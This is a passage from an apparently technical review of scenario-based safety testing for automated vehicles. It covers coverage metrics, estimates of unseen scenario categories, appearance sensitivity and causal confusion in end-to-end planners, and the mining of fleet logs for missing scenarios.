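A person needs 10 to 15 minutes to label a scene, according to *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025), so labelling the scenes from a large fleet requires software. The researchers used 90,000 scenes from a fleet of automated vehicles and 68 types of conflict from an American study of human drivers. A mostly automatic procedure designed by experts labelled 10,000 of the scenes. The researchers trained a vision-language model on most of these and used it to label the other 80,000. They then trained a small network to predict the labels from features that the vehicle's perception software had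 already computed. The small network took about a tenth of the time the larger model did, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.80, compared with 0.84 for the larger model.

That accuracy is useful for finding common conflicts but risky for declaring rare ones covered. Suppose a conflict never occurs in the 90,000 scenes, and the network wrongly reports it in one scene per 1,000. The database then appears to contain 90 examples. The network's features may carry information about light or texture, but its output consists of 68 types that people defined to study human driving. None of these types represents a failure that depends on texture, so the coverage figure cannot show when the database lacks scenes that would trigger one.

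Mühlenstädt and Bause compare recordings with a catalogue by turning each traffic scene into a graph. Road users are the points, and the lines between them represent relations such as following, driving alongside or oncoming. Software then searches the graph for 18 typical patterns, such as a cut-in at a junction. Across real recordings from six American cities (the Argoverse data set) and simulated traffic from CARLA, these patterns covered 62% of the road users. The comparison between the two data sets is more informative:

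| Pattern | Share of Argoverse scenes | Share of CARLA scenes |
|---|---|---|
| One car following another, with no one else nearby | 31.8% | 42.3% |
| Oncoming traffic at a junction | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| Cut-out at a junction | 8.2% | 0.3% |
| Following and overtaking in the same scene | 15.2% | 1.8% |

A developer can see at once which situations to add to the simulation. Mühlenstädt and Bause also train a network to convert each graph into a list of numbers, so that similar scenes lie close together. A real scene with no simulated scene nearby indicates a gap, even if nobody had identified that situation in advance. But similarity depends on what the graph contains, mainly types of road user, speeds, distances and relations, so two scenes that differ only in the position of the sun have the same graph.

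### Estimating categories nobody has seen

These measures compare a catalogue with known tags, known classes or existing recordings. In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) observe that it is always possible to find a new scenario type in the real world, so testers need a criterion for stopping. They base theirs on the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets a person must buy to collect every type of coupon when each packet contains a random one. Scenario types are the coupons, and each observed scenario is a packet.

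If there are 24 equally common types, a collector needs 91 packets on average to get them all. If one type occurs only once in 10,000 packets, the average is at least 10,000. *Navigating Dimensionality through State Machines in Automotive System Validation* (2024) notes variants of the problem in which the types differ in frequency or the collector does not know how many types exist. Both complications apply to traffic.

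*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) turns the question round. Given a data set of a certain size, it asks how common a category must be for the data set to contain it with a chosen confidence. A cautious version of the calculation needs no knowledge of the number of categories. The chance that n independent scenarios all miss a category of frequency p is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn). At most 1/p categories can be that common, so the chance of missing any of them is at most e^(−pn) / p. Setting this to 5% gives

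n = ln(1 / (0.05p)) / p.

For p = 1/10,000, n is about 122,000. A developer with that many independent scenarios can be 95% confident of having seen every category that accounts for at least 1 in 10,000 scenarios. Rarer categories may still be missing, and there could be any number of them.

A second method estimates how often such categories will turn up. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Turing. In the plain form given by *Cardinality Estimation Meets Good-Turing* (2015), the probability that the next observation belongs to an unseen category is approximately

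P(new) ≈ N₁ / n,

where N₁ is the number of categories seen exactly once in n observations. If a developer has observed 10,000 scenarios and 25 categories occurred once each, the chance that the next scenario is new is about 25 / 10,000 = 0.25%.

The estimate comes from comparing each of the 10,000 scenarios with the other 9,999. A scenario's category is missing from the others only if it occurs once, which is true of 25 scenarios. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) calls the estimated quantity the missing probability mass, meaning the total probability of all categories absent from the sample.

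At 0.25%, a vehicle that goes through 60 scenarios an hour would meet a new category about every seven hours. The estimate is rough because it relies on a random count of only 25, and the true value could easily be anywhere from 0.1% to 0.4%. It also gives only the total probability of unseen categories. A related formula, Chao's lower bound, estimates the number of unseen categories as at least N₁² / (2N₂), where N₂ is the number of categories seen exactly twice. If ten categories occurred twice, the bound is 25² / 20, or about 31. Neither formula measures how dangerous the unseen categories are.

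A single observation of a category is also too little to support a claim about safety. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the method by setting a minimum number of observations per category, so that the estimate includes categories with too few examples as well as those with none. It applies the method to sensor data rather than traffic, but the same approach would suit a scenario database, where a developer may want 100 cut-ins in rain before drawing conclusions.

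Good-Turing estimation assumes that the next scenario comes from the same distribution as the previous ones. An estimate from summer driving in Munich does not apply to winter or to another city, and it becomes outdated when electric scooters appear. The observations should also be independent. If the 10,000 scenarios come from 20 drivers on one route, they contain much less information than 10,000 scenarios from different places.

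The other assumption is a fixed labelling scheme, and the estimate depends on how detailed the labels are. If every scenario is either "motorway" or "other road", no category occurs just once and the estimate is zero. If the labels record each gap to the millimetre, nearly every scenario in the same traffic is unique and the estimate approaches 100%. Software that assigns every scene to the nearest existing category also produces an estimate close to zero, because it never reports a new one. Similarly, if the scheme has no label for shadows, an unfamiliar shadow does not count as a new category, even if it is new to the model that drives the car.

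### The premises of a coverage argument

*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, a paper from September 2026, complains that there are still no coverage criteria to guide the selection of tests for autonomous vehicles. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) seems too pessimistic about selection, since the measures above do show developers which tests are missing. But none of these measures converts a percentage into a probability of failure. For that, a developer needs a coverage argument, the inference from passing tests across a scenario space to acceptable safety in the ODD. It has five premises:

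1. The categories exhaust the domain, so every situation the vehicle can meet in its ODD belongs to a catalogue entry.
2. The parameters include everything that affects the outcome.
3. The vehicle's behaviour between tested points resembles its behaviour at them.
4. The test environment is valid, so a vehicle that passes there would also pass on the road.
5. Exposure is known, so the tester can weight each result by how often the situation occurs.

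| Premise | What it concerns | What a coverage percentage contributes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Categories | Mainly traffic | Evidence about recorded traffic, under the chosen labels |
| 2. Parameters | The system | Nothing |
| 3. Behaviour between points | The system | The spacing of the tests, but not how quickly behaviour changes between them |
| 4. Test environment | The system and its test set-up | At most a count of the runs that reviewers accepted as valid |
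| 5. Exposure | Mainly traffic | Assurance that each category has a minimum number of recordings |

The first and fifth premises are mainly but not entirely about traffic, because the vehicle's own driving affects what other road users do, such as how often they cut in. A developer can still improve the evidence for both by recording more driving, and can use the results for every vehicle with the same ODD.

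A coverage percentage cannot support the premises about the system, because it depends only on the tests and the scenario catalogue. Suppose two vehicles go through the same 1,000 concrete scenarios, and one of them swerves at certain shadows that the tests do not include. Both get the same percentage, even if a premise is true of one vehicle and false of the other. Pretschner, Hauer and Schmidt make a related argument that a recorded drive may be a good test for one system and irrelevant to another. They argue that each new system therefore needs its own test cases, and that reusing recordings is generally equivalent to random testing.

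The earlier cut-in example illustrates the third premise. The careful driver's test at an initial gap of 25 metres ended with 7 metres to spare. If the tester knows that the remaining gap changes by at most one metre for each metre of change in the initial gap, this test rules out a crash for every initial gap between 18 and 32 metres. If the remaining gap could change by ten metres per metre, the test would cover only 0.7 metres on either side of 25. The tester would then need ten times as many tests to cover the same range of initial gaps, and 1,000 times as many if the same were true of three parameters.

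The coverage needed to support the conclusion therefore depends on how abruptly the vehicle's behaviour can change. For an end-to-end model, testers need evidence of how abruptly it can change with unmodelled variables such as lighting, as well as with the gap and the speeds.

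## Whether scenario parameters capture what end-to-end models respond to

A concrete cut-in scenario specifies the gap and the two cars' speeds, but usually not the colour of the other car, the angle of the sun or the buildings beside the road. If an end-to-end model responds to any of these, it can pass one rendering of the scenario and crash in another, although the catalogue treats both as the same test. The coverage argument assumes that this rarely happens, because its second premise is that the parameters include everything that affects the outcome. Testers can check this premise for a particular model by fixing all the parameters and measuring how much the outcome still varies.

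### Variation between and within cells

Let θ stand for the scenario's parameters, and let Y be 1 if a run ends in a crash and 0 if it does not. A cell is the set of all runs with the same θ. The variance of Y then has two parts:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y|θ]) + E[Var(Y|θ)]

Here E[Y|θ] is the crash probability in a cell, averaged over everything the parameters do not specify. The first term measures how much this probability differs between cells. The second measures how much the outcome varies within a cell on average, and dividing it by the total variance gives the within-cell share. If the share is 0%, the tests in a cell either all end in a crash or all end without one, so one test per cell is enough. If it is 100%, all cells have the same crash probability, and knowing the gap and the speeds does not help predict the outcome.

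Suppose one in ten renderings of a particular cell ends in a crash. The chance that n independent renderings all pass is 0.9ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 29, so testers need 29 renderings for a 95% chance of seeing a crash. For the renderings to be independent, each needs a new random draw of everything the parameters don't specify, since 29 runs on one street in the same light may reveal little more than a single run.

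Suppose a catalogue has 1,000 equally common cells. Vehicle A crashes in every rendering of 10 cells, and vehicle B crashes in 10% of the renderings of each of 100 cells. Both crash in 1% of runs, so Var(Y) is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 for each. For A, all of this variance lies between cells. For B, the within-cell term is 0.1 × (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.009, or 91% of the total. If testers run one randomly drawn rendering per cell, they should see about 10 crashes with either vehicle, so on average they estimate both crash rates correctly. But they find every weak cell of A and only about 10 of B's 100, and they record a pass in the other 90. If they run every test in dry weather at noon, their estimate of B's crash rate may also be wrong.

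The within-cell share alone doesn't show how dangerous a vehicle is. For example, a vehicle that crashes once in a million runs in every cell has a share of 100%. Some of the variation is also unrelated to appearance. DiffusionDrive starts each plan from random noise, so it may propose different paths for identical images.

### Repainting the scene

The most direct evidence comes from tests that change the images but not the traffic. *The Constant Eye* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to repaint each of 2,304 scenes from the NAVSIM benchmark in ten styles, such as heavy snow, dusk, dappled light and an old photograph. The road layout and the positions of the other vehicles barely changed. The study then scored three camera-based planners out of 100 on five of the styles, none of which had appeared in the planners' training.

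| Planner | Original images | Repainted images | Drop | Drop if also trained on other styles | Drop with a frozen image network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 84.5 | 76.0 | 10.1% | 3.8% | 1.0% |
| DiffusionDrive | 87.3 | 80.4 | 7.9% | 5.3% | 0.7% |
| GTRS-Dense | 87.9 | 82.9 | 5.8% | 3.1% | 0.7% |

The frozen image network in the last column is DINOv3, which Meta trained on a large general collection of images. Wang and colleagues kept its weights fixed and trained only the later parts of each planner on driving data. When they also trained the image network on driving data, in a test with a smaller version of DINOv3, the planner's score on the ordinary NAVSIM test rose slightly, from 86.4 to 86.8, but its drop on repainted images grew from 2.2% to 7.5%. Much of the sensitivity therefore seems to come from training on driving recordings, which teaches the network to use any visual detail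 that helps predict the recorded driver's path. Freezing the image network has a drawback in principle, since the planner is no longer trained as a whole.

These average scores do not give a within-cell share. A 10% average drop could mean that every scene scored slightly worse or that a tenth of them failed completely. The share could be calculated from the benchmark, because each scene exists in 11 versions, but the result would depend on how often each style occurs on real roads. Heavy snow is a weather parameter that a catalogue can already include, and the old-photograph style does not occur on real roads. NAVSIM is also open-loop, so small errors cannot grow.

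*Fail2Drive*, which lets models drive in CARLA, found a different result. Across its 100 pairs of routes, seven learned models completed 22.8% fewer routes on average when the routes were changed. For the four best models, the paper reports a combined score, out of 100, for each type of change. Replacing a pedestrian with an animal, or altering a stop sign or the car ahead, lowered the score by 7.2% on average. Harmless additions, such as pedestrians standing on the pavement, had even less effect. Unfamiliar obstacles that the car had to steer around lowered the score by about 34%, and situations that required unfamiliar behaviour, such as waiting at a completely blocked road, lowered it by about 54%.

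One obstacle was a wall across the road, usually printed with a life-size picture of a road. The scores of all four models fell from nearly 100 to zero. SimLingo, a camera-based model, planned a path along the printed road. But one of the five walls was plain brick, and no model passed that test either, so the picture cannot fully explain the failures.

PlanT 2.0 receives exact object positions and no images, yet its score dropped by 25%, more than that of any camera-based model. At a construction site, its score fell from 100 to zero when the researchers removed the traffic cones but left the large warning sign in the lane. It had apparently learned to change lanes for cones rather than for a blocked lane. Lighting and texture cannot explain this failure, because the planner receives no images. Anyone could add the presence of cones to a scenario catalogue as a parameter, but nobody would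 think to test it separately, because a human driver avoids the obstacle either way.

### Cues that accompany the right action

PlanT's cones are an example of causal confusion. In imitation learning, a network learns to reproduce what human drivers did, and any feature that predicts their actions reduces the training error, whether or not it caused them. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites the standard example, from de Haan and others, of a network that relies on a brake-indicator light. The light comes on because the driver brakes, so it predicts braking in recordings. When the network drives on its own, the light stays off until the network brakes, so the cue is useless. Giving the network more information can therefore make it drive worse. Planners that scored well with blank images relied on the car's own motion in the same way.

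*Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) lists some of the remedies developers have tried, including randomly hiding the car's past motion during training and letting the model practise in reconstructed streets, with rewards for good driving. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) still calls such shortcuts an open challenge. It adds that newer driving models built on language models score better, but ordinary driving scores cannot show whether these models reason about causes or have found new shortcuts in the language.

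CADET looks for such shortcuts in a finished planner. It deletes one detected object at a time from the planner's internal representation and measures how far the planned path moves. It then calculates from the object's position, speed and type whether the object could physically matter. If deleting an object moves the path a lot but the object could not matter, the planner may be relying on a shortcut. Guo and colleagues first tried the method on 400 artificial scenes and a simple planner with two built-in flaws. The planner braked for mailboxes and, in sunshine, for billboards. CADET found these objects with an F1 score of 0.92, against 0.50 for the next-best method. After PEGASUS, Bosch's engineers recommended this kind of trial on a known flaw.

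They then examined SparseDrive, a camera-based end-to-end planner, on 81 recorded moments with 4,016 detected objects. On average, objects that could matter moved the planned path 9.5 times as far as objects that could not. But in some frames, an irrelevant object moved the path as far as a relevant one. A catalogue entry for a cut-in has no parameter for a car parked well off the road, so the effect of such a car would count as within-cell variation.

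The average is reassuring, but the method can only delete objects that the planner has detected, so it cannot measure the influence of a shadow or a building. Its definition of relevance is also narrow. A child standing still on the pavement would probably count as irrelevant, although a careful driver might slow down.

### Crashes into a car the planner had detected

Seyam and colleagues wanted to reduce crashes by training planners on scenes that target their weaknesses. They first sorted every NeuroNCAP run of DiffusionDrive by whether the planner crashed and whether it detected the threatening vehicle. They counted the vehicle as detected if the planner's own detections included it at least half the time when it was 5 to 35 metres away.

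| Threat | Crash, vehicle detected | Crash, vehicle missed | No crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 6.8% | 0.0% | 93.1% |
| Frontal | 52.5% | 4.5% | 42.9% |
| Side | 50.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% |
| All runs | 27.8% | 1.2% | 71.0% |

DiffusionDrive had detected the vehicle it hit in 95.9% of crashes, and SparseDrive in 95.8%. DiffusionDrive's figure stayed between 89.3% and 97.8% under stricter and looser definitions of "detected". So in the typical crash in these tests, the planner had roughly the right object list but chose the wrong path. This is fairly good news for scenario testing, because scenario catalogues describe object lists.

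To find more such crashes without rendering video for every attempt, the researchers built a stand-in for each planner and worked in four steps:

1. They copied the part of the network that plans the path and froze its weights. A small additional network, trained for the purpose, converted the true positions of vehicles and lanes and the car's own motion into the internal features that this part normally receives from the cameras.
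2. An optimiser adjusted another car's acceleration and steering to make it meet the path that the stand-in planned. It sorted the attempts by timing and approach angle to keep them varied.
3. For each attack, a geometric search looked for an escape path that cleared the attacker by at least 4 metres after a reaction time of one second. The researchers discarded the 15% of attacks that had none.
4. They rendered 50 scenes per planner as six-camera video and retrained its planning part to follow the escape paths.

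Each planner was then tested on NeuroNCAP again after training on its own scenes, the other planner's scenes, or scripted scenes with stationary and oncoming vehicles. The crash rates below weight the three kinds of threat equally, so DiffusionDrive starts at 37.5% rather than 29%.

| Training scenes | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Scripted | 17.9% | 34.3% |
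| Aimed at SparseDrive | 12.2% | 30.8% |
| Aimed at DiffusionDrive | 15.7% | 19.2% |

Each planner improved most when trained on the scenes generated against it. DiffusionDrive improved by 18.3 percentage points with its own scenes and by 6.7 with SparseDrive's. The difference was much smaller for SparseDrive, which improved by 15.8 points with its own scenes and by 12.3 with DiffusionDrive's. The study shows that weaknesses can be specific to a planner, but it covers only two planners, with three training runs per result, which is too few to tell how specific weaknesses usually are.

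The optimiser changed only the other car's movement, and the stand-in received only positions, lanes and motion, so every weakness it found lies in quantities that a catalogue can include. This therefore doesn't show that scenario parameters miss what matters. The two planners fail in different parts of the same parameter space. The attacks on DiffusionDrive were mostly cut-ins, while those on SparseDrive also included head-on approaches and sudden braking. This supports searching the parameter space separately for each vehicle rather than using a fixed list of critical scenarios for all of them.

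In a less prominent test that bears more directly on the parameters, Seyam and colleagues compared the stand-ins with the real planners on 5,119 recorded moments of ordinary driving. The stand-ins predicted 57% of SparseDrive's collisions and 54% of DiffusionDrive's, so knowing the objects, lanes and motion was enough to predict only slightly more than half. The other collisions may depend on something in the images. They may also reflect the stand-ins' own errors, because the additional network is about a hundred times smaller than the planner. The unexplained 43% to 46% is therefore probably an overestimate of what the object-level description leaves out. The comparison also rests on only about 80 collisions for one planner and 70 for the other.

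*Challenger* (2025) is harder to interpret because its comparison with standard nuScenes tests changes both the other car's path and the source of the images, so it does not separate variation between cells from variation within them. It generates video in which another car cuts in or closes in from a blind spot, and according to Seyam and colleagues, planners collide up to 26 times as often as in the standard tests. In their own runs, collision rates remained low, rising from 0.094% to 1.00% for SparseDrive and from 0.079% to 1.67% for DiffusionDrive. Challenger is also open-loop. Training on similar scenes cut DiffusionDrive's collision rate on Challenger to 0.63%, but it still crashed in 38.8% of closed-loop tests, no better than before.

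### Red lights that are easy for one model and hard for another

The DriveE2E benchmark sorts its junction scenes into eight categories of driving behaviour. Yu and colleagues report that UniAD succeeded in 100% of the scenes that required stopping at a red light, and VAD in 22.7%. The exact gap is uncertain because UniAD's percentages by category fit 175 scenes, whereas VAD's fit all 200 in the validation set. UniAD's overall success rate of 47% is also a share of 200, so the 25 missing scenes counted as failures in that figure. The table converts the percentages into numbers of successful scenes on that basis. TCP is a simpler planner that uses only the front camera, and the version tested here outputs a path.

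| Category | Scenes | UniAD | VAD | TCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping at a red light | 22 | 18 | 5 | 16 |
| Left turn | 26 | 15 | 12 | 2 |
| Right turn | 24 | 11 | 10 | 3 |
| Straight on | 36 | 13 | 13 | 7 |
| Competing with other vehicles | 36 | 13 | 14 | 8 |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | 34 | 13 | 11 | 8 |
| Yellow light | 17 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| U-turn | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 200 | 94 | 70 | 51 |

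Counted this way, UniAD stopped correctly in 82% of the red-light scenes, still far more than VAD's 23%. This category accounts for more than half of the difference between their totals, and their results are similar in most of the others. TCP does worse than VAD overall, but it handled three times as many red lights as VAD and a sixth as many left turns.

Yu and colleagues describe stopping at a red light as one of the simpler tasks, as most drivers would. This was true for UniAD and TCP, but VAD did better at turning left than at stopping at red lights. A tester who used TCP's results to decide where VAD needed more tests would have concentrated on left turns and neglected red lights. Testers therefore have to measure each category's difficulty separately for each model.

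The models had little training (one pass through 400 scenes for UniAD and two for VAD), so a fully trained VAD might stop reliably. The result also concerns differences between models, so it does not show that the categories describe any one model badly. If VAD does fail at most red lights, for example, then "red light" is a very informative label for VAD.

### How much human categories explain

The failure table for DiffusionDrive allows a rough calculation of how informative such labels can be. Its last row implies that about 53% of the runs had a stationary threat, 26% a frontal one and 21% a threat from the side. The crash rates in the three groups were about 7%, 57% and 50%, around an overall rate of 29%. The total variance is 0.29 × 0.71 ≈ 0.206, and the variance between the three groups is

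0.53 × (0.07 − 0.29)² + 0.26 × (0.57 − 0.29)² + 0.21 × (0.50 − 0.29)² ≈ 0.055,

or about 27% of the total. A single label with three possible values thus accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in the outcome. The labels are ordinary human ones, and the reason for the difference is easy to understand, since braking is enough for a stationary car but not for an oncoming one.

The other 73% includes the effects of the speeds, angles and positions, which a logical scenario would specify, as well as those of the street and the rendering, so the within-cell share could be anywhere below 73%. Exactly half of the runs with a side threat ended in a crash, which would fit some streets always producing a crash and others never doing so. If so, the street matters a great deal, but the reason might be the width of the lane, which a catalogue can include, or the look of the houses, which it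 usually leaves out.

Modular stacks also have within-cell variation, because their detectors are learned networks that can miss a car in low sun. Hoss and colleagues report the argument that nobody can fully specify what such a perception system should do except through its training data, so any test of it is incomplete. But engineers can measure a detector's errors separately, whereas for an end-to-end model they have to measure how the images affect the driving itself, which takes a closed-loop run every time.

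Engineers can also add parameters to a catalogue. Suppose runs in the one-in-ten cell always end in a crash when the sun is low and straight ahead, and never otherwise. Making the sun's position a parameter splits that cell in two and removes the within-cell variation. Adding a parameter can never increase the within-cell term, because knowing more about a scene cannot, on average, make the outcome less predictable. But it does increase the number of cells, and ten extra yes-or-no parameters multiply that number by 1,024. Engineers can also only add a parameter that they have identified and know how to vary. That is possible for the sun's position, but harder if the model responds to some combination of textures that has no name.

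The larger effects in these studies mostly come from things people can describe, such as the direction of a threat, an unfamiliar obstacle or a missing cone, which suggests that human categories are relevant to end-to-end models. There is also good evidence that appearance has a moderate effect, at least for models whose image networks learned from driving data. None of these studies measured the within-cell share, so its size remains unknown.

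### From research models to cars on sale

SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive have about 90 million parameters each and learned from nuScenes, which contains less than six hours of recordings. Tesla and Wayve train on recordings from far more places and kinds of weather, which should weaken some shortcuts. If drivers often brake near a particular building in Boston, a network that also learns from other cities is less likely to associate such buildings with braking. More varied data do not help with a cue that accompanies the right action everywhere. As Guo and colleagues point out, when a coincidence holds in all the training data, no statistic computed from those data can distinguish it from a cause.

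Crash investigations give some evidence about cars on sale. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving after four crashes in which the car had driven into sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of them killed a pedestrian in November 2023, before Tesla released the end-to-end version 12, so that crash is weak evidence about end-to-end driving. A within-cell share also can't be calculated from the four crashes without a count of comparable drives. The crashes are consistent with the idea that visibility matters, and ISO 34502 already covers visibility as a perception disturbance.

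The camera can affect a model's output as much as the scene does. Yu and colleagues trained a vehicle detector on their simulated images. It scored 0.632 on simulated images but 0.129 on real ones from nuScenes, where the same network trained on nuScenes scored 0.591. They attribute most of the loss to differences in the sensor data, such as image processing and compression, and note that two real vehicles with different cameras have similar problems. A within-cell share measured on a research model with simulated cameras is therefore a poor guide to the share for a production vehicle, which a developer would have to measure with the vehicle's own software and cameras.

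### An experiment that would measure the share

A tester can make such a measurement with existing tools. The tester picks one logical scenario, such as the cut-in on a straight road, draws 1,000 concrete scenarios in proportion to their exposure, and runs each one twice in closed loop. Both runs use the same gap, speeds and lane width. The tester draws everything else, including the street, the lighting and the other car's paint, at random and independently for each run.

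Two runs per cell are enough because of a convenient property of yes-or-no outcomes. If a cell has crash probability p, the chance that its two runs end differently is 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance within the cell. The within-cell term is therefore half the share of pairs that disagree. Suppose that both runs crash in 5 of the 1,000 pairs and exactly one run crashes in 30. That makes 40 crashes in 2,000 runs, a rate of 2%, and

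total variance = 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196

within-cell variance = 30 / (2 × 1,000) = 0.015

within-cell share = 0.015 / 0.0196 ≈ 77%.

If the parameters had completely determined the outcome, the 40 crashes would have formed 20 pairs with no disagreements. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 35 informative pairs, and a good vehicle would crash too rarely for this method to work. The tester can then use the smallest remaining gap as the outcome and calculate the within-cell term as half the average squared difference between the two runs in each pair.

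Several precautions would make the result more trustworthy:

- The tester repeats some runs with identical renderings. Any variation that remains comes from the simulator or from randomness in the planner, and has to be subtracted.
- A new appearance must not change what the right action is. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (2024) describes such a filter. Its researchers used image generators to restyle a simulator for four lane-keeping networks and removed every style that would have called for different driving, which left 52.
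- The streets have to be numerous. With the 14 drives in NeuroNCAP, many pairs would share a street, and the experiment would underestimate the variation.
- A sample of the pairs that disagree should go to a proving ground or a second kind of simulator, since rendering errors also produce disagreements.

Running a modular stack through the same pairs would show whether the end-to-end model is worse in this respect. If the end-to-end model's share is high, the tester can look for the reason by changing one thing at a time. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) does this by removing one object at a time from a CARLA scene, keeping everything else the same, and measuring how PlanT 2.0's driving changes. The same procedure works for a shadow or a paint colour if the simulator can switch it off. The tester then adds any variable that proves important to the scenario parameters.

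The result also affects how a developer should allocate a fixed number of runs. One rendering per cell is always best for estimating the overall crash rate, because each additional cell also adds a new rendering. A developer who wants to claim that a particular cell is safe needs repeated renderings of that cell, and a single pass there is weak evidence when the within-cell share is high.

The experiment can detect sensitivity only to what varies between renderings, so even if the within-cell share is zero, the model could still crash into the car with a photograph on its back.

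## How fleet logs are searched for scenarios the catalogue lacks

A simulator varies only the conditions that testers specify. To find situations missing from the catalogue, developers search their fleets' recordings of public roads, where everything varies, including the paint on other cars. This is part of scenario mining, the search of recorded driving for segments that match a known scenario or fit none. Useful segments are rare, and the search software has to detect situations that nobody has defined in advance.

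### From the road to the database

The six-camera set-up described earlier produces about 26 million values per time step. At ten images a second and one byte per value, that is more than 900 gigabytes an hour before compression. A test vehicle can bring its disks back to a depot, but a customer's car has to send its data over a wireless connection, so its software must select which data to keep while the car is being driven.

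The car typically keeps the last several seconds of data in a buffer and saves them when a trigger fires. A trigger is a condition the software checks continuously, and hard braking is a simple example. In a 2021 talk, Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, said his team had written 221 triggers by hand. One of them fired when radar and camera data did not match.

After the upload, larger networks label the recording. They have more computing time than the car had, and they can use later images to label earlier ones. In an example Karpathy described in 2019, Tesla had its cars send recordings in which another vehicle moved into their lane. Software then automatically labelled the seconds before each move as the start of a cut-in. A network trained on these clips ran in the background in customers' cars, and its wrong predictions triggered the next uploads.

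Software then compares the labelled segments with the catalogue. A cut-in with ordinary parameter values adds one to the count for its category. Segments that match nothing go to reviewers, who have to separate new situations from labelling errors.

Triggered uploads cannot show how often a scenario occurs. If cars send only the cut-ins that ended in hard braking, the database omits the gentle ones. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) derives this frequency, called exposure, from scenarios found in a continuous flow of data. Alternatively, each car can count its own cut-ins and driving hours, which requires less data transfer than uploading the images.

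### Rules and tags

StreetWise, a scenario database run by the Dutch research organisation TNO, collects scenarios from recorded driving. De Gelder and other TNO researchers published a two-step search method in 2020. Software first gives each vehicle tags for each stretch of time, such as "braking", "changing lane" or "ahead in the same lane". It then looks for combinations of tags that match a scenario. In a cut-in, for example, another vehicle changes lanes and ends up ahead in the same lane, while the subject vehicle keeps its lane. Engineers define "changing lane" once and can reuse the tag for cut-outs and overtaking.

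Rules like these run quickly, and an engineer can see why a segment matched. Their accuracy depends heavily on the definitions, as the widely differing counts of cut-ins in highD showed, so an accuracy figure for one set of rules is weak evidence of how accurate another set will be.

Tracking errors can also look like unusual scenarios. Schallau and colleagues suggest checking the data with the same temporal logic they use to classify it. For example, a formula can require that each vehicle is in only one lane at a time, and any recording that violates it probably contains an error.

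A rule-based search can find new scenarios only in the driving that no rule matched. In the highD dataset, ten scenario categories left about a quarter of the driving time unmatched. This unmatched driving is unsorted, and most of it is harmless.

### Clusters and outliers

Clustering sorts segments without predefined categories. Software describes each segment with a list of numbers, such as the other car's position and speed at 20 evenly spaced moments. A common algorithm, k-means, then works as follows:

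1. Choose a number of groups, k, and a starting centre for each.
2. Assign every segment to the nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average of its segments.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

Engineers watch a few segments from each group and compare them with the catalogue. A group that matches no entry may be a new category. But k-means assigns every segment to a group, so a single wrong-way driver can end up in a large group of ordinary oncoming traffic. Density-based algorithms such as DBSCAN avoid this by leaving isolated segments unassigned. With both methods, the result depends on how engineers weight the measurements, such as how many metres of gap count as much as one metre per second of speed.

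A learned embedding replaces the hand-picked numbers with the output of a neural network. CLIP, an OpenAI network trained on captioned images, gives a picture and its description similar embeddings, so it can be used to search images by text. *RefAV* (Davidson, Ramanan and Peri, 2025) tested this on driving logs. It compared pictures of each tracked object with a description such as "car turning left" and kept the objects that were similar enough for more than half of their track. This scored 17.2 out of 100 on a measure explained below. A baseline that used only the type of object, and so returned every car for that description, scored 19.2. CLIP did worse because each picture showed a single object without its movement or its neighbours.

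Anomaly detection searches for segments unlike any others. One method flags the segments with the largest average distance to their ten nearest neighbours in an embedding. Another flags images where a network's predictions have low confidence. In SegmentMeIfYouCan, a 2021 benchmark for detecting unfamiliar objects in road photographs, a simple confidence score reached an average precision of only about 28%. The best method, which was also trained on photographs of things not normally found on roads, reached about 85%.

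An unusual scene is not necessarily dangerous, and dirt on the lens also counts as an anomaly. For an end-to-end model, it makes sense to measure distance from the training data in the model's own internal features, since a large distance means the model represents the scene differently from those it was trained on. But if those features are the same for a plain car and a car with a large photograph on its back, the search will not flag the second car as unusual.

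### Searching in plain language

An engineer looking for "a cyclist between two lanes of stopped traffic" would rather type that phrase than write a rule to find it. Davidson and colleagues built a test for this kind of search, with 10,000 descriptions and 1,000 short recordings from the Argoverse 2 data set. The search software has to decide whether the described event occurs in a recording, when it occurs and which road users take part.

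RefProg uses a language model to turn a scenario description into a small program. The model can use 28 functions, such as "turning", "accelerating" and "changing lanes", and combine them with "and", "or" and "not". The program then runs on the tracks of all road users. The main measure, HOTA-Temporal, combines how well a method finds the right road users with how well it follows each one, counting only the time when the description is true.

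RefProg scored 50.1 with tracks from ordinary detection software and 64.8 with the correct tracks, so tracking errors account for about 15 of the lost points. The other 35 are lost mainly because the programs do not match the descriptions. When Davidson and colleagues used a language model to write programs for the data set, it often reversed relations, so that a search for bicycles in front of a car returned cars in front of bicycles. RefProg also fails when it has no function for what the engineer wants to find, such as rain. Engineers can add functions, but Davidson and colleagues do not consider this practical at scale.

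The Argoverse 2 scenario-mining challenge uses this test every year.

| HOTA-Temporal | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Best entry | 53.4 | 38.5 |
| RefProg baseline | 50.2 | 26.3 |

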